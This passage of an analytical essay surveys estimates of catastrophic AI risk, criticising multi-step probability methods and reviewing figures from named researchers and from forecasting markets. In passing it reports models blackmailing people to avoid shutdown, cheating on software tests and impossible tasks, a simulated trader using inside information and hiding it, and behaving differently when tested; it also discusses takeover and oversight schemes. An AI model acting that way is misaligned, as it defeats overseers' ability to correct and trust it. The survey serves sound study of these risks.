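Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. He argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so the final estimate depends largely on the number of steps. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares feared it was mostly a product of the format. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

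Soares thought the format pushed the estimate down, partly because a single chain leaves out other routes to disaster. Somebody might deploy an unsafe system by accident, for instance, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He also wrote a chain for survival, which biases the estimate the other way. In it, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Moderate-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give only a 22.5% chance of survival. He did not endorse those figures, but used them to show that a forecaster can get a low or a high risk estimate by choosing which outcome to break into steps.

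Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three of those conditions, whereas almost any scenario in which AI takes power involves enormous damage and a loss of human control. He accepted that some disasters could happen even if his second or third premise were false, but doubted that they made up half of the risk. If they did, his total would double to about 10%, still far from Soares's estimate.

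The second problem is that people fail to condition each step on the earlier ones. The forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake when he broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. Success at one stage was evidence that Trump was an effective campaigner, so it should have raised the estimate of his chances at the next. Similarly, general incompetence in government and industry could make several of Carlsmith's premises true at once.

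Soares found the effect in his own answers. His six probabilities gave 69%, while a three-premise version gave 77%. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he said the multiple-stage fallacy was part of the reason his overall estimate was more pessimistic than the 44%.

Carlsmith conceded some of this. He was already considering raising his probability for the fifth premise, because a world with trillion-dollar AI failures might well be one where AI takes over completely. Raising it from 40% to 60% would bring his overall estimate to 7.7%. But he thought multiplying is right when a prediction requires several separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Where several steps share a cause, he would make that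 cause a premise. He saw little connection between how hard alignment is in itself and how soon AGI arrives or how well institutions respond.

Another argument for multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is that it lowers estimates. Forecasters of geopolitical events often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic outcome when they have a plausible story about how it could begin. The same correction suits AI risk only if people's first guesses about it are too high, which is disputed.

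Carlsmith's own three-premise version also gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), whereas three answers of 50% would give 12.5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith was already used to the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith multiplied a single number for each step, although he was unsure about all of them. In 2022 Froolow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, re-analysed the risk using a distribution of possible values for each step. In this kind of calculation, a computer draws one value for each step, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The typical result is lower than the mean.

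A small example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. A forecaster who uses the average, 50%, for every step gets a risk of 12.5%. The distributions allow eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
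| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean of the eight is still 12.5%, but seven of them are below it. A product of probabilities is large only if every one of them is high.

So using distributions does not by itself make catastrophe less likely. The overall probability is the mean, which in this example equals the estimate from single numbers. The lower typical value means most of the risk comes from a minority of possible situations, so it would be very useful to learn whether the real world is one of them.

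All this assumes that the steps vary independently. If all three were high together or low together, the mean risk in the example would be 36.5%, nearly three times as high. A reader who took Froolow's survey on the steps to AI catastrophe pointed out that a reliable test for misalignment would probably depend on the same advances in understanding AI systems as alignment itself, so success at one should make success at the other more likely. Carlsmith had also experimented with distributions and noted that they missed some correlations.

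### Two later estimates

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He gave the figure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. He lists five ways to escape, each with a probability that assumes the others have failed:

- 10% that nobody builds superintelligent agents
- 70% that roughly today's training methods produce no catastrophic misalignment ("alignment by default")
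- 70% that researchers solve alignment with better methods
- 60% that people shut AI down after a near miss
- 20% that the AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone

All five must fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

His second and third steps together give something close to a chance of success, which nothing in Carlsmith's report does. If people build superintelligence, he gives them a 91% chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment (70%, plus 70% of the remaining 30%). This is a lower bar than full alignment, because a system could ignore its developers' intentions in many ways without killing or disempowering everyone.

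Bentham's Bulldog argues that developers can reward good behaviour across many situations, including unusual ones, whereas evolution, the book's main analogy, could not plan ahead. He adds that current models have not seriously considered a takeover in their written reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour from models too weak to take over doesn't settle the question, because many different drives could produce it in training and nobody can tell which of them a much more capable system would pursue.

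Soares's point about conditioning also applies to his 70% for better methods. That figure assumes today's methods have already failed on a superintelligence, in which case alignment is probably harder than he expected. If the figure were 30%, his total would rise to 6%.

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, worked through the podcaster Liron Shapira's list of claims that would each block catastrophe. Robins's post a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), gives the earlier total as 3.38% rather than 2.76%. The difference matches a change in one step, the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe, from 50% to 25%.

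| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| AI will not try to conquer the universe | 50%, later 25% | 25% |
| Aligning superintelligence is tractable | 20% | 20% |
| Aligned superintelligence brings peace | 80% | 80% |

Fast progress made him more confident that AGI was coming, and AI systems that took actions they described as wrong made him doubt that intelligence leads to good behavior. But he became more hopeful that people would stop a misaligned AGI, because a series of smaller incidents had got the attention of companies and governments. Together, these changes raised the estimate he got from the steps only from 37.5% to 42.2%.

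In 2025 he then multiplied the result by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6, which accounted for most of the rise in the final figure. He made these adjustments because past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters were unworried, and AI developers and officials seemed unworried too. One commenter observed that the adjustments would have kept his answer below about 9% whatever the result of the earlier steps. He also applied them incorrectly, because he called them Bayes factors, which multiply odds, but used them to multiply a probability. Applied correctly, they would have reduced 37.5% to about 5%.

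In 2026 he dropped the first and third adjustments. He combined two estimates, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 40% to his own 42.2%. The result was 17.42%. The same method would have given 15.5% with the previous year's steps, so about 12 points of the 14-point increase come from the new method.

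Robins did not change his estimate for the step on aligning superintelligence, so his fivefold rise reflects no new evidence about whether alignment will succeed. He thinks current techniques are nowhere near good enough and suspects that no group can permanently control another that is much smarter, though he hopes for new methods. In 2025 he said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge particular alignment strategies. Replacing his 20% with the 70% that Bentham's Bulldog gives to better methods would lower his final figure only to about 12%, partly because he thinks a fifth of futures with aligned superintelligence still go badly.

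## Personal estimates by prominent researchers

Few researchers explain the reasoning behind their estimates as fully as Carlsmith did. Most give a single number in an interview or blog post, and they are often estimating the probabilities of very different events.

| Person | Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley | August 2019 | About 10% | AI turns against people and causes extinction, if people focused on the long-term future do no extra work |
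| Nate Soares, MIRI | 2021 | Over 77% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI researchers | Late 2023 | About 1% | Catastrophic AI takeover |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Harlan Stewart, MIRI | 2026 | 75% | In a couple of decades, the future holds less value than the past did |
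| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover within ten years |
| Christiano | 2026 | 20–30% | Present methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI |
| David Dalrymple, formerly of ARIA, a UK research agency | July 2026 | Under 5% | "Doom", divided among five scenarios |

None of these estimates is the chance that alignment succeeds. Christiano's 2026 figure comes closest, but it concerns whether present methods could work, and developers might still apply them badly. Amodei's 25%, which Transformer quotes, is the top of the 10% to 25% range he gave earlier, and that range also covers misuse.

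### How Christiano's numbers fit together

Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He published his 2023 list because people who asked him about "a really bad outcome from AI" meant different things by it. His broadest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. It has four parts:

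| Part of the 46% | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people built take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones that do | 7% |
| Most humans die without an AI takeover | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

His estimates for the two kinds of takeover add up to the 22%. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within the ten years, with 11 points from takeovers and 9 from other causes. So he expected about half of takeovers to leave most people alive, at least at first.

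The 15% for systems that people built comes closest on the list to measuring failure by human alignment researchers, and it is only about a third of the 46%. The 7% also involves an alignment failure, but by then AI systems would be designing their own successors.

Christiano asked readers to treat his estimates as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate was closely related to his work, and he advised readers not to defer to him even on that.

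In replies to readers, he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if people made no effort to prevent it. Realistic efforts would therefore remove about 35 percentage points of risk. He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since companies fix some safety problems just to make a good product. When someone asked how much more worried he would be if every alignment researcher quit, he said his predictions had little to do with the research then under way. He thought it was quite unclear how hard alignment was. The 35 points include the effect of everything that companies and governments will do, as well as the alignment field's work.

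Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a P(doom) of about 12%, roughly a quarter of Christiano's 46%. Christiano's figure combines a 20% chance that most humans die with a 26% chance that most survive in a ruined world. Buterin put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which leaves at most 3% for futures of the second kind. Those futures therefore account for at least 23 of the 34 points between the two estimates.

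### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure

According to Shapira, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky dislikes the word "doom". In an apparently serious essay posted on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chances of survival would take them from 0% to 0%. He suggested measuring progress in the logarithm of the odds, because percentages hardly change that close to zero. Soares has given an ordinary probability, the figure of over 77% in his review of Carlsmith's report.

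*The Problem*, from their institute, MIRI, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. This condition leaves room for people to decide not to build it, which is what MIRI wants. Someone who gives extinction a 95% chance if superintelligence is built, and gives governments a 20% chance of preventing its construction, has an overall estimate of 76%. The overall estimate is lower because governments might intervene, not because alignment is more likely to succeed. Stewart's 75% also allows for people refusing to build superintelligence, and he gave it as his own view, not MIRI's.

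Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the main reason for such high conditional estimates. Below a certain level of capability, an AI can't kill everyone or resist people who want to change its goals. Above that level, it must never try to do either, because it would succeed. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here they can only study failures that happen below that level, and their methods have to work above it the first time.

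One critic of the book replied that if alignment is failing, the failures will grow with capability, so people would see serious ones in the real world long before any could kill everyone. A defender answered that this still leaves one step nobody can test in advance. I think the crux, as in other fields, is whether small failures have the same causes as the large one. Christiano, writing in 2026, thought they might, but did not find this reassuring. In his view, a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward would not have to change in any conceptually surprising way to become one that would try to take over the US government.

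Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of how carelessly people were behaving but disagreed about the likely outcome. In 2023 he gave humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the alignment field stopped growing and produced no very surprising insights. This view makes sense if nobody knows how hard alignment is, but makes little sense if it is as hard as MIRI believes.

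### The case for optimism

Shah's figure is now mainly of historical interest. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, before chatbots were widely used, he guessed, extremely roughly, that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by turning against people, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that developers could correct systems already in use, and he expected them to fix the underlying faults. His guess assumed that ordinary safety work would continue.

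Belrose and Pope base their 1% estimate on how much access developers have to an AI. Developers can read and change every number inside it, adjust all of those numbers through training, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Nobody has that kind of control over another person. But reading the numbers is much easier than understanding them. Christiano calls a modern model a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" and thinks this is at the root of the alignment problem.

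Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his safety job in December 2025, relies more on how models behave. He argued that developers had trained models more and more intensively with rewards, which the classic theory predicted would produce systems with strange aims of their own, but the models got better at following their developers' intentions. He cites an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader used inside information. The rate fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged this and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. He thinks the model inferred that its managers wanted it to make the illegal trade and then cover it up, and that it had little reason to think otherwise. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained a model against a lie detector and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

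He took seriously the objection that the models might be too weak to attempt a takeover. He answered that they were also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody had found one there.

Readers disputed the evidence. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the instructions told it to report the problem instead. Another posted a conversation in which he asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it apparently could not read, and it made up quotations that fit what he was looking for. Others thought this was an ordinary error, since an invented quotation will resemble the one requested. Garriga-Alonso called it a reliability problem and "a bit of an update". These cases weaken the claim that models reliably do what people intend, though none of them looks like a plan to seize power.

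He valued the existing alignment work, and told researchers at Anthropic that everyone would be "in terrible shape" if they all quit. He thought the existing level of investment was working and that more speculative research would add little. A person can therefore be confident that alignment will succeed, and credit existing work for much of that, while seeing little value in adding another researcher.

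### What changed during 2025

Early in 2025, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was nervous about models trained heavily by reward. They were cheating on software tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and most would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. He wrote an internal memo about this, but in *Alignment is not solved*, written in early 2026, he said the memo had not aged well.

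Anthropic's main measurement was an automated audit. One AI puts the model under test into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Training on a modest amount of data aimed at behaviour like blackmail had reduced such behaviour to essentially zero in these tests.

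A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic looked inside Opus 4.5 for signs of this and removed a set of training data that had been making it better at spotting evaluations. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so Leike thought test awareness explained little of the improvement. He could not vouch for other companies' models. He called the audit "very imperfect", and the people reporting the progress were also responsible for achieving it. The result is still some evidence of progress, because simple fixes could have failed and Leike had expected trouble.

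Others saw a similar trend. *Have we already lost?* (2026) says that improvised alignment methods have lasted longer than some people expected, and counts this as a reason for hope. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) grants that more capable models have also been more aligned by several measures, but finds the improvement too small for the higher stakes. For example, if a model goes wrong half as often while people give it ten times as many important tasks, the number of serious failures rises fivefold.

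### Dalrymple's fall to 5%

In January 2026, David Dalrymple made the largest public revision, cutting his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so by his figures, further alignment work could reduce the risk by at most 5–8 percentage points.

His earlier pessimism came from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat a version that had studied many. It persuaded him that an AI could become formidable without learning any human values. But language models start from human writing, and he told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, that they now understood human values well enough to be probably "in the right basin". He meant that further development, including AI improving AI, would tend to correct their values rather than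 corrupt them. He still called the remaining risk unacceptable.

Part of Dalrymple's evidence is an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and bad as a single direction, so that training on one virtue improves the others. He adds that this should make misaligned models easy to notice, and that companies will avoid them because they don't sell.

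The rest comes from long conversations with each new model. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had been checking since GPT-2 whether models were becoming wise. He thought OpenAI's o3 was a pathological liar, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first to move in the right direction. Two later versions of Opus seemed to him a step back.

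By then his estimate was below 5%, which he split into five dangers of about one point each:

- He is wrong that capable AI tends towards wisdom.
- Economic competition takes the land that people need for food, for instance to build solar farms.
- Somebody uses AI to create a catastrophic disease.
- A country attacks with military AI, believing it has the advantage.
- Two powerful and violent coalitions go to war.

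Only the first is clearly an alignment failure, so his estimate for alignment failure is about 1%, close to Belrose and Pope's. He also regards the gradual disempowerment of biological humans over the next century as "100% inevitable" and not necessarily bad. Someone with those expectations could give a very high answer to the 2026 summit's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment while reporting a P(doom) of 5%.

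In *Dialogue*, a January 2026 exchange with Dalrymple, Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, objected that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question. He saw no sign that they had discovered what goodness is. He also thought that people who have long conversations with a model gradually adopt its associations and tastes. Dalrymple agreed that models still often try to deceive their users, and compared them to a student who has understood calculus but makes mistakes in the exam. He accepted that his main evidence would look suspicious to others and told the podcast that he "can't even transfer" it, so it gives other people little reason to lower their estimates as far as he did.

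Dalrymple would guard against occasional betrayals by having many AIs work together. Suppose 20 systems decide by majority vote, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against its users on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least 11 do so on the same day is about 2 in 10^28. If they share a flaw and all fail together, the chance is still one in a thousand each day, or about 31% over a year. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised this worry about a million copies of Claude. Dalrymple thought that giving the copies different instructions would probably provide enough variety, and that using different underlying models would help further. The scheme's safety depends almost entirely on whether he is right that this would be enough variety.

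### The untested superhuman case

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thought in late 2025 that current models were "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he explained why this gave him little reassurance. People can still read what a model did, judge whether it was acceptable, correct any fault they find, and check that the correction worked. Once a model's work is too complex for them to judge, they can no longer correct its faults or check the corrections. Leike agrees, describing present work as alignment "on easy mode" and saying that aligning superintelligence is still unsolved.

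Hubinger had put numbers on three ways for training to produce a misaligned model, and by late 2025 he had revised one of them.

| How misalignment could arise | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce it | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Training by reward brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | No new figure |
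| Training by reward on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | No new figure, but still his greatest concern |

If the three dangers are independent, his 2024 figures imply a 32% to 43% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Revising only the first lowers this to between 29% and 39%. The change is small because he had always thought the first danger was the least likely.

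Developers have already seen models take on bad characters, but only ones that are easy to catch. A model that threatens blackmail tends to write down its reasons, in a style that seems to come from fiction about evil robots. Hubinger expects more capable models to imitate a realistic superintelligence, and a misaligned one could be much better at hiding. Garriga-Alonso takes the lack of plots in models' written reasoning as good evidence that there are none, because current models can't conceal them. Hubinger thinks this evidence may not carry over to later models because it depends on that inability.

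Developers had done little training on long tasks, so power-seeking from such training had hardly had a chance to appear. Training a system to run a business for years rewards it for gathering money and influence and for staying in operation. An agent with lasting aims of its own would also have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changed those aims. Hubinger thought companies were clearly moving towards training on long tasks because an AI chief executive would be very valuable.

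Since Leike and Hubinger wrote, AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, which makes it hard to deny that models are superhuman in at least one field. But mathematics is an easy test of oversight, because a computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found. Nothing comparable can check a business strategy or a plan for aligning the next model.

Hubinger describes how hard alignment as a whole might be using a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science, to impossible. Hubinger thinks developers can cope with a problem as hard as the steam engine, and that the evidence has not ruled out one as hard as Apollo. A writer on LessWrong tried to attach amounts of work to these labels, largely by asking AI models for rough estimates. The results were 15,000–30,000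 person-years for making steam engines safe, about 3.5 million for Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it, and 3,600–27,000 for the work already done on alignment. The writer guessed that alignment was 10% to 20% done and very likely would not be finished in time. The comparison is crude, but it shows why a person can be impressed by recent progress and still expect alignment to take too long.

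### Handing the research to AI

Leike's optimism depends on building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it, so that they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. The model would be at their level, so they could still read and understand its work. If human researchers could eventually align a superintelligence, the model could too, and much faster. By early 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts.

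The weak point is work that needs judgement and has no clear right answer. Leike's team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of such tasks and made little progress. He hopes to avoid the problem by choosing research problems whose results can be measured, or by having models repeat their most interesting experiments many times. A commenter replied that every part of research requires judgement, even choosing which results to plot. Copies of a single model could also all make the same mistake, whereas human scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they make different ones.

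Hubinger supports automation too, but doesn't want to rely on it. The hard problems may arrive while research still needs a lot of human labour. The automated researcher must also be aligned itself, and in a race it might have too little time. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave a similar assessment of the leading companies' plans in a June interview with Reed (2026). He thought the plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

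Shlegeris's 35% estimate for AI takeover covers the next ten years, so it already accounts for the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives later. If he gave such AI an 80% chance of arriving within the decade, the risk of takeover once it arrived would be about 44%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in the next decade. This is close to Dalrymple's January estimate, although he and Shlegeris disagree sharply about whether AI will take over.

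Christiano returned to ARC as its director in 2026 and gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. By "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The remaining 70–80% is the chance that existing methods could be made to work. He thinks it fairly likely that they could be made to work but AI takes over anyway because developers apply them poorly. Existing methods could also fail without a takeover if researchers found a replacement in time. His overall probability of takeover is also about 20–30%, which he calls a bit of a coincidence.

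The two can match. For example, suppose present methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and researchers find a replacement in half of those cases. That leaves a 12.5% risk of takeover. For the total to reach 25%, developers would also have to fail in about one sixth of the cases where present methods could have worked, so half of the risk would come from poor use of methods that were good enough.

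Christiano is more worried about current models than Leike is. Penalising bad behaviour may teach a model to avoid the penalty rather than the behaviour, and he thinks evidence from the last few years has made this look more likely. A sufficiently capable model that learned this might escape human control so that it could cheat without being punished. ARC hopes to explain mechanically why a trained model behaves as it does, and then predict how it will behave in untested situations.

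He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. After accounting for smaller benefits and for what others might do anyway, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce takeover risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional return for one organisation.

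## Forecasting questions on whether alignment will be solved

Forecasting platforms keep score of people's predictions, which nobody does for the estimates researchers give in interviews and blog posts. On Metaculus, people give probabilities for questions with resolution criteria, the rules for declaring the answer yes or no, and the site later scores their forecasts. On Manifold, users bet play money, and the price of a bet on "yes" serves as the probability. One Metaculus question comes closer than any of the surveys to measuring the chance that alignment succeeds before a deadline.

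### The control problem before "weak" AGI

Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved...* asks whether a solution will come before anyone builds "weak" AGI. By December 2024, 211 people had answered. Their median answer was 1%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 4%. The estimate had been 10% in April 2022, according to *AI safety and timelines*, an entry in a Metaculus essay contest.

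The question covers the whole control problem, so either alignment or a reliable way of limiting what an AI can do would count. But the solution has to come before weak AGI. If researchers find one afterwards, even years before anyone builds superintelligence, the answer is still "no".

Weak AGI is an odd deadline. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* defines it as a single software system that can pass four tests a typical college-educated person would find easy: a modest version of the Turing test, which it must pass reliably, a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that only the Atari test was left. But he credited the other three passes to three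 different models, and the definition requires one system to pass every test. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet against it because of the Atari game and the single-system rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was October 2025.

In mid-2026 the weak-AGI question was still open. About 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 3 September 2027.

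| When | Control problem solved before weak AGI | Median date of weak AGI | Median gap from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 10% | 2037 | About 6 months |
| Autumn 2024 | 1% | April 2028 | 42 months |
| Mid-2026 | – | September 2027 | 28 months |

Shorter timelines could explain most of the fall from 10% to 1%. Suppose that forecasters in April 2022 thought a solution equally likely in each of the fifteen or so years until 2037. By September 2024, only three and a half years remained before the new median date, and the same yearly chance gives about 2.4%, which is within the middle half of the answers. If they expected most of the progress to come late, when the field would be larger and AI could help, losing those last years would lower the probability further. Some forecasters may also have become more pessimistic about alignment itself, but the fall alone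 doesn't show that they did.

The rule about late solutions has also become more important. In 2022 the essay dismissed it because the window between AGI and superintelligence looked so short. The median for that gap on *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be...* (casens, 2021) had grown to 42 months by casens' November 2024 figures, then fell to 33 months in October 2025 and 28 in mid-2026. Forecasters therefore now expect a gap of more than two years, and a solution found during it would come in time for superintelligence but still count as a "no".

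Someone quite optimistic about alignment could therefore answer 1%. In early 2026, Leike was encouraged by progress at Anthropic but still called the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. The median date for weak AGI was then at most a couple of years away. Forecasters may also have expected people to limit AI without anybody calling the problem solved. In September 2024, 149 of them gave a median of 77% on Haifisch's question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, which gives it fewer ways to act on the world.

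### What forecasters expect after AGI

Metaculus forecasters considered a good outcome much more likely than a timely solution to the control problem. The 2022 essay also included a question on whether the transition to superintelligence would be positive, assuming somebody builds one. Forecasters gave "no" a 41% chance, leaving 59% for a good transition. At the time, they gave the control problem a 10% chance of being solved before weak AGI. Even if every such solution led to a good transition, roughly 49 of the 59 percentage points would come from futures in which the problem was still unsolved when weak AGI arrived. The subtraction is rough because different people may have answered the two questions, but the difference is large.

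Nor is the 41% an estimate of extinction. The essay estimated that separately by multiplying three Metaculus figures:

- a 30% chance that the human population falls by at least a tenth within some five-year period this century
- a 20% chance that AI is the cause, if there is such a catastrophe
- a 67% chance that a catastrophe caused by AI reduces the population by at least 95%

The product is about 4%. It covers only this century and does not assume that anyone builds superintelligence, so the two figures can't show exactly how much of the 41% was for extinction. The rest could include futures where people survive but lose most of what they value.

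Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend...* (2022) asks for a separate estimate of the risk for each period in which AGI might arrive. It gives 28% for AGI in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. It gives 50% for each of the two periods before 2030, but Metaculus also sets the slider to 50% by default, so those two figures may not be actual forecasts. The decline across the later periods is consistent with the idea that more time makes alignment more likely to succeed. It could equally reflect other differences, since people may have spent decades being careful if AGI takes until 2060 to build.

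Questions in the series "Five Years After AGI" are judged five years after AGI arrives, whenever that is. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a median forecast of 1.8% from 142 forecasters in November 2025, and 1% from 168 forecasters by mid-2026. *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024) concerns something much closer to a deep form of alignment. Philosophical competence means, roughly, that AI can reason well about questions that nobody can settle by experiment, such as what is good. In November 2025, 44 forecasters gave this an 11% chance. The two low forecasts are compatible, because people can survive for five years with AI that is bad at philosophy.

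### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. In *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges...*, NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users whether OpenAI would announce this by the end of June 2027. The median forecast was 1% in September 2025, with 215 forecasters, and still 1% in June 2026, with 218. An announcement is easy to check, but OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work, or another laboratory could find one that does.

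OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, and two questions resolved "no" within days, which ended betting on them before the team's four-year deadline. One was Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, which had 108 traders. Its rules called for a "no" if the team dissolved and Yudkowsky did not think it had succeeded. Naming a single judge made the question easier to settle, but a trader who expected OpenAI to succeed could still have bet on "no" because Yudkowsky would be hard to convince.

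The other was Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?*, with 163 traders. Its creator admitted that "significant breakthrough" was subjective and promised not to bet. Both "no" answers reflect what happened to a team, while alignment research continued at OpenAI and elsewhere.

Two further Manifold questions concern what OpenAI says. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence before 2030?* resolves "yes" only if OpenAI's leaders unanimously declare that they are at least 95% confident. It resolves "no" if they think their plan is merely a good enough bet to try. The opposite question, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align a superintelligence, after 2027?*, resolves "yes" only if there is an official statement or a clear consensus among senior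 leaders. Both resolve "no" if the company says nothing definite.

Peter McCluskey tried a broader test with three Manifold questions, which he announced in March 2025 in *AI markets on Manifold*, a post on his blog Bayesian Investor. Two are about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The third, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, stood at 35% with about ten traders.

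McCluskey will settle the third question one year after Metaculus declares that AGI exists, under a stricter definition than weak AGI. For a yes, at least 90% of leading AI developers must by then have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. The plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the moon landing. Two thirds of well-informed people must also think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and there must be little reason to expect that delaying for more safety research would lower P(doom). Despite these demanding criteria, the market's 35% is far above Metaculus's 1%. One likely reason is that McCluskey's deadline falls after AGI, when AI could help with the plan. But the market has so few traders that its price could be little more than the opinion of two or three people. A yes also wouldn't guarantee that the plan works,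 since developers could agree on one that later fails.

### Why the answers are hard to settle

Nobody has an agreed test for a solution to the control problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) asks how people would know that they had solved it, and points out that control has to last while the system keeps learning. A method could pass every test on one model and fail on the next. Mathematicians, by contrast, know how to check the kind of proof needed for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which had 230 forecasters and a probability of 38% in November 2025. A question's definition of success can also be narrow. Under a Manifold question about a "huge alignment effort", a global project that took as long as it needed would count, but ordinary training at Anthropic that happened to give Claude the right aims would not.

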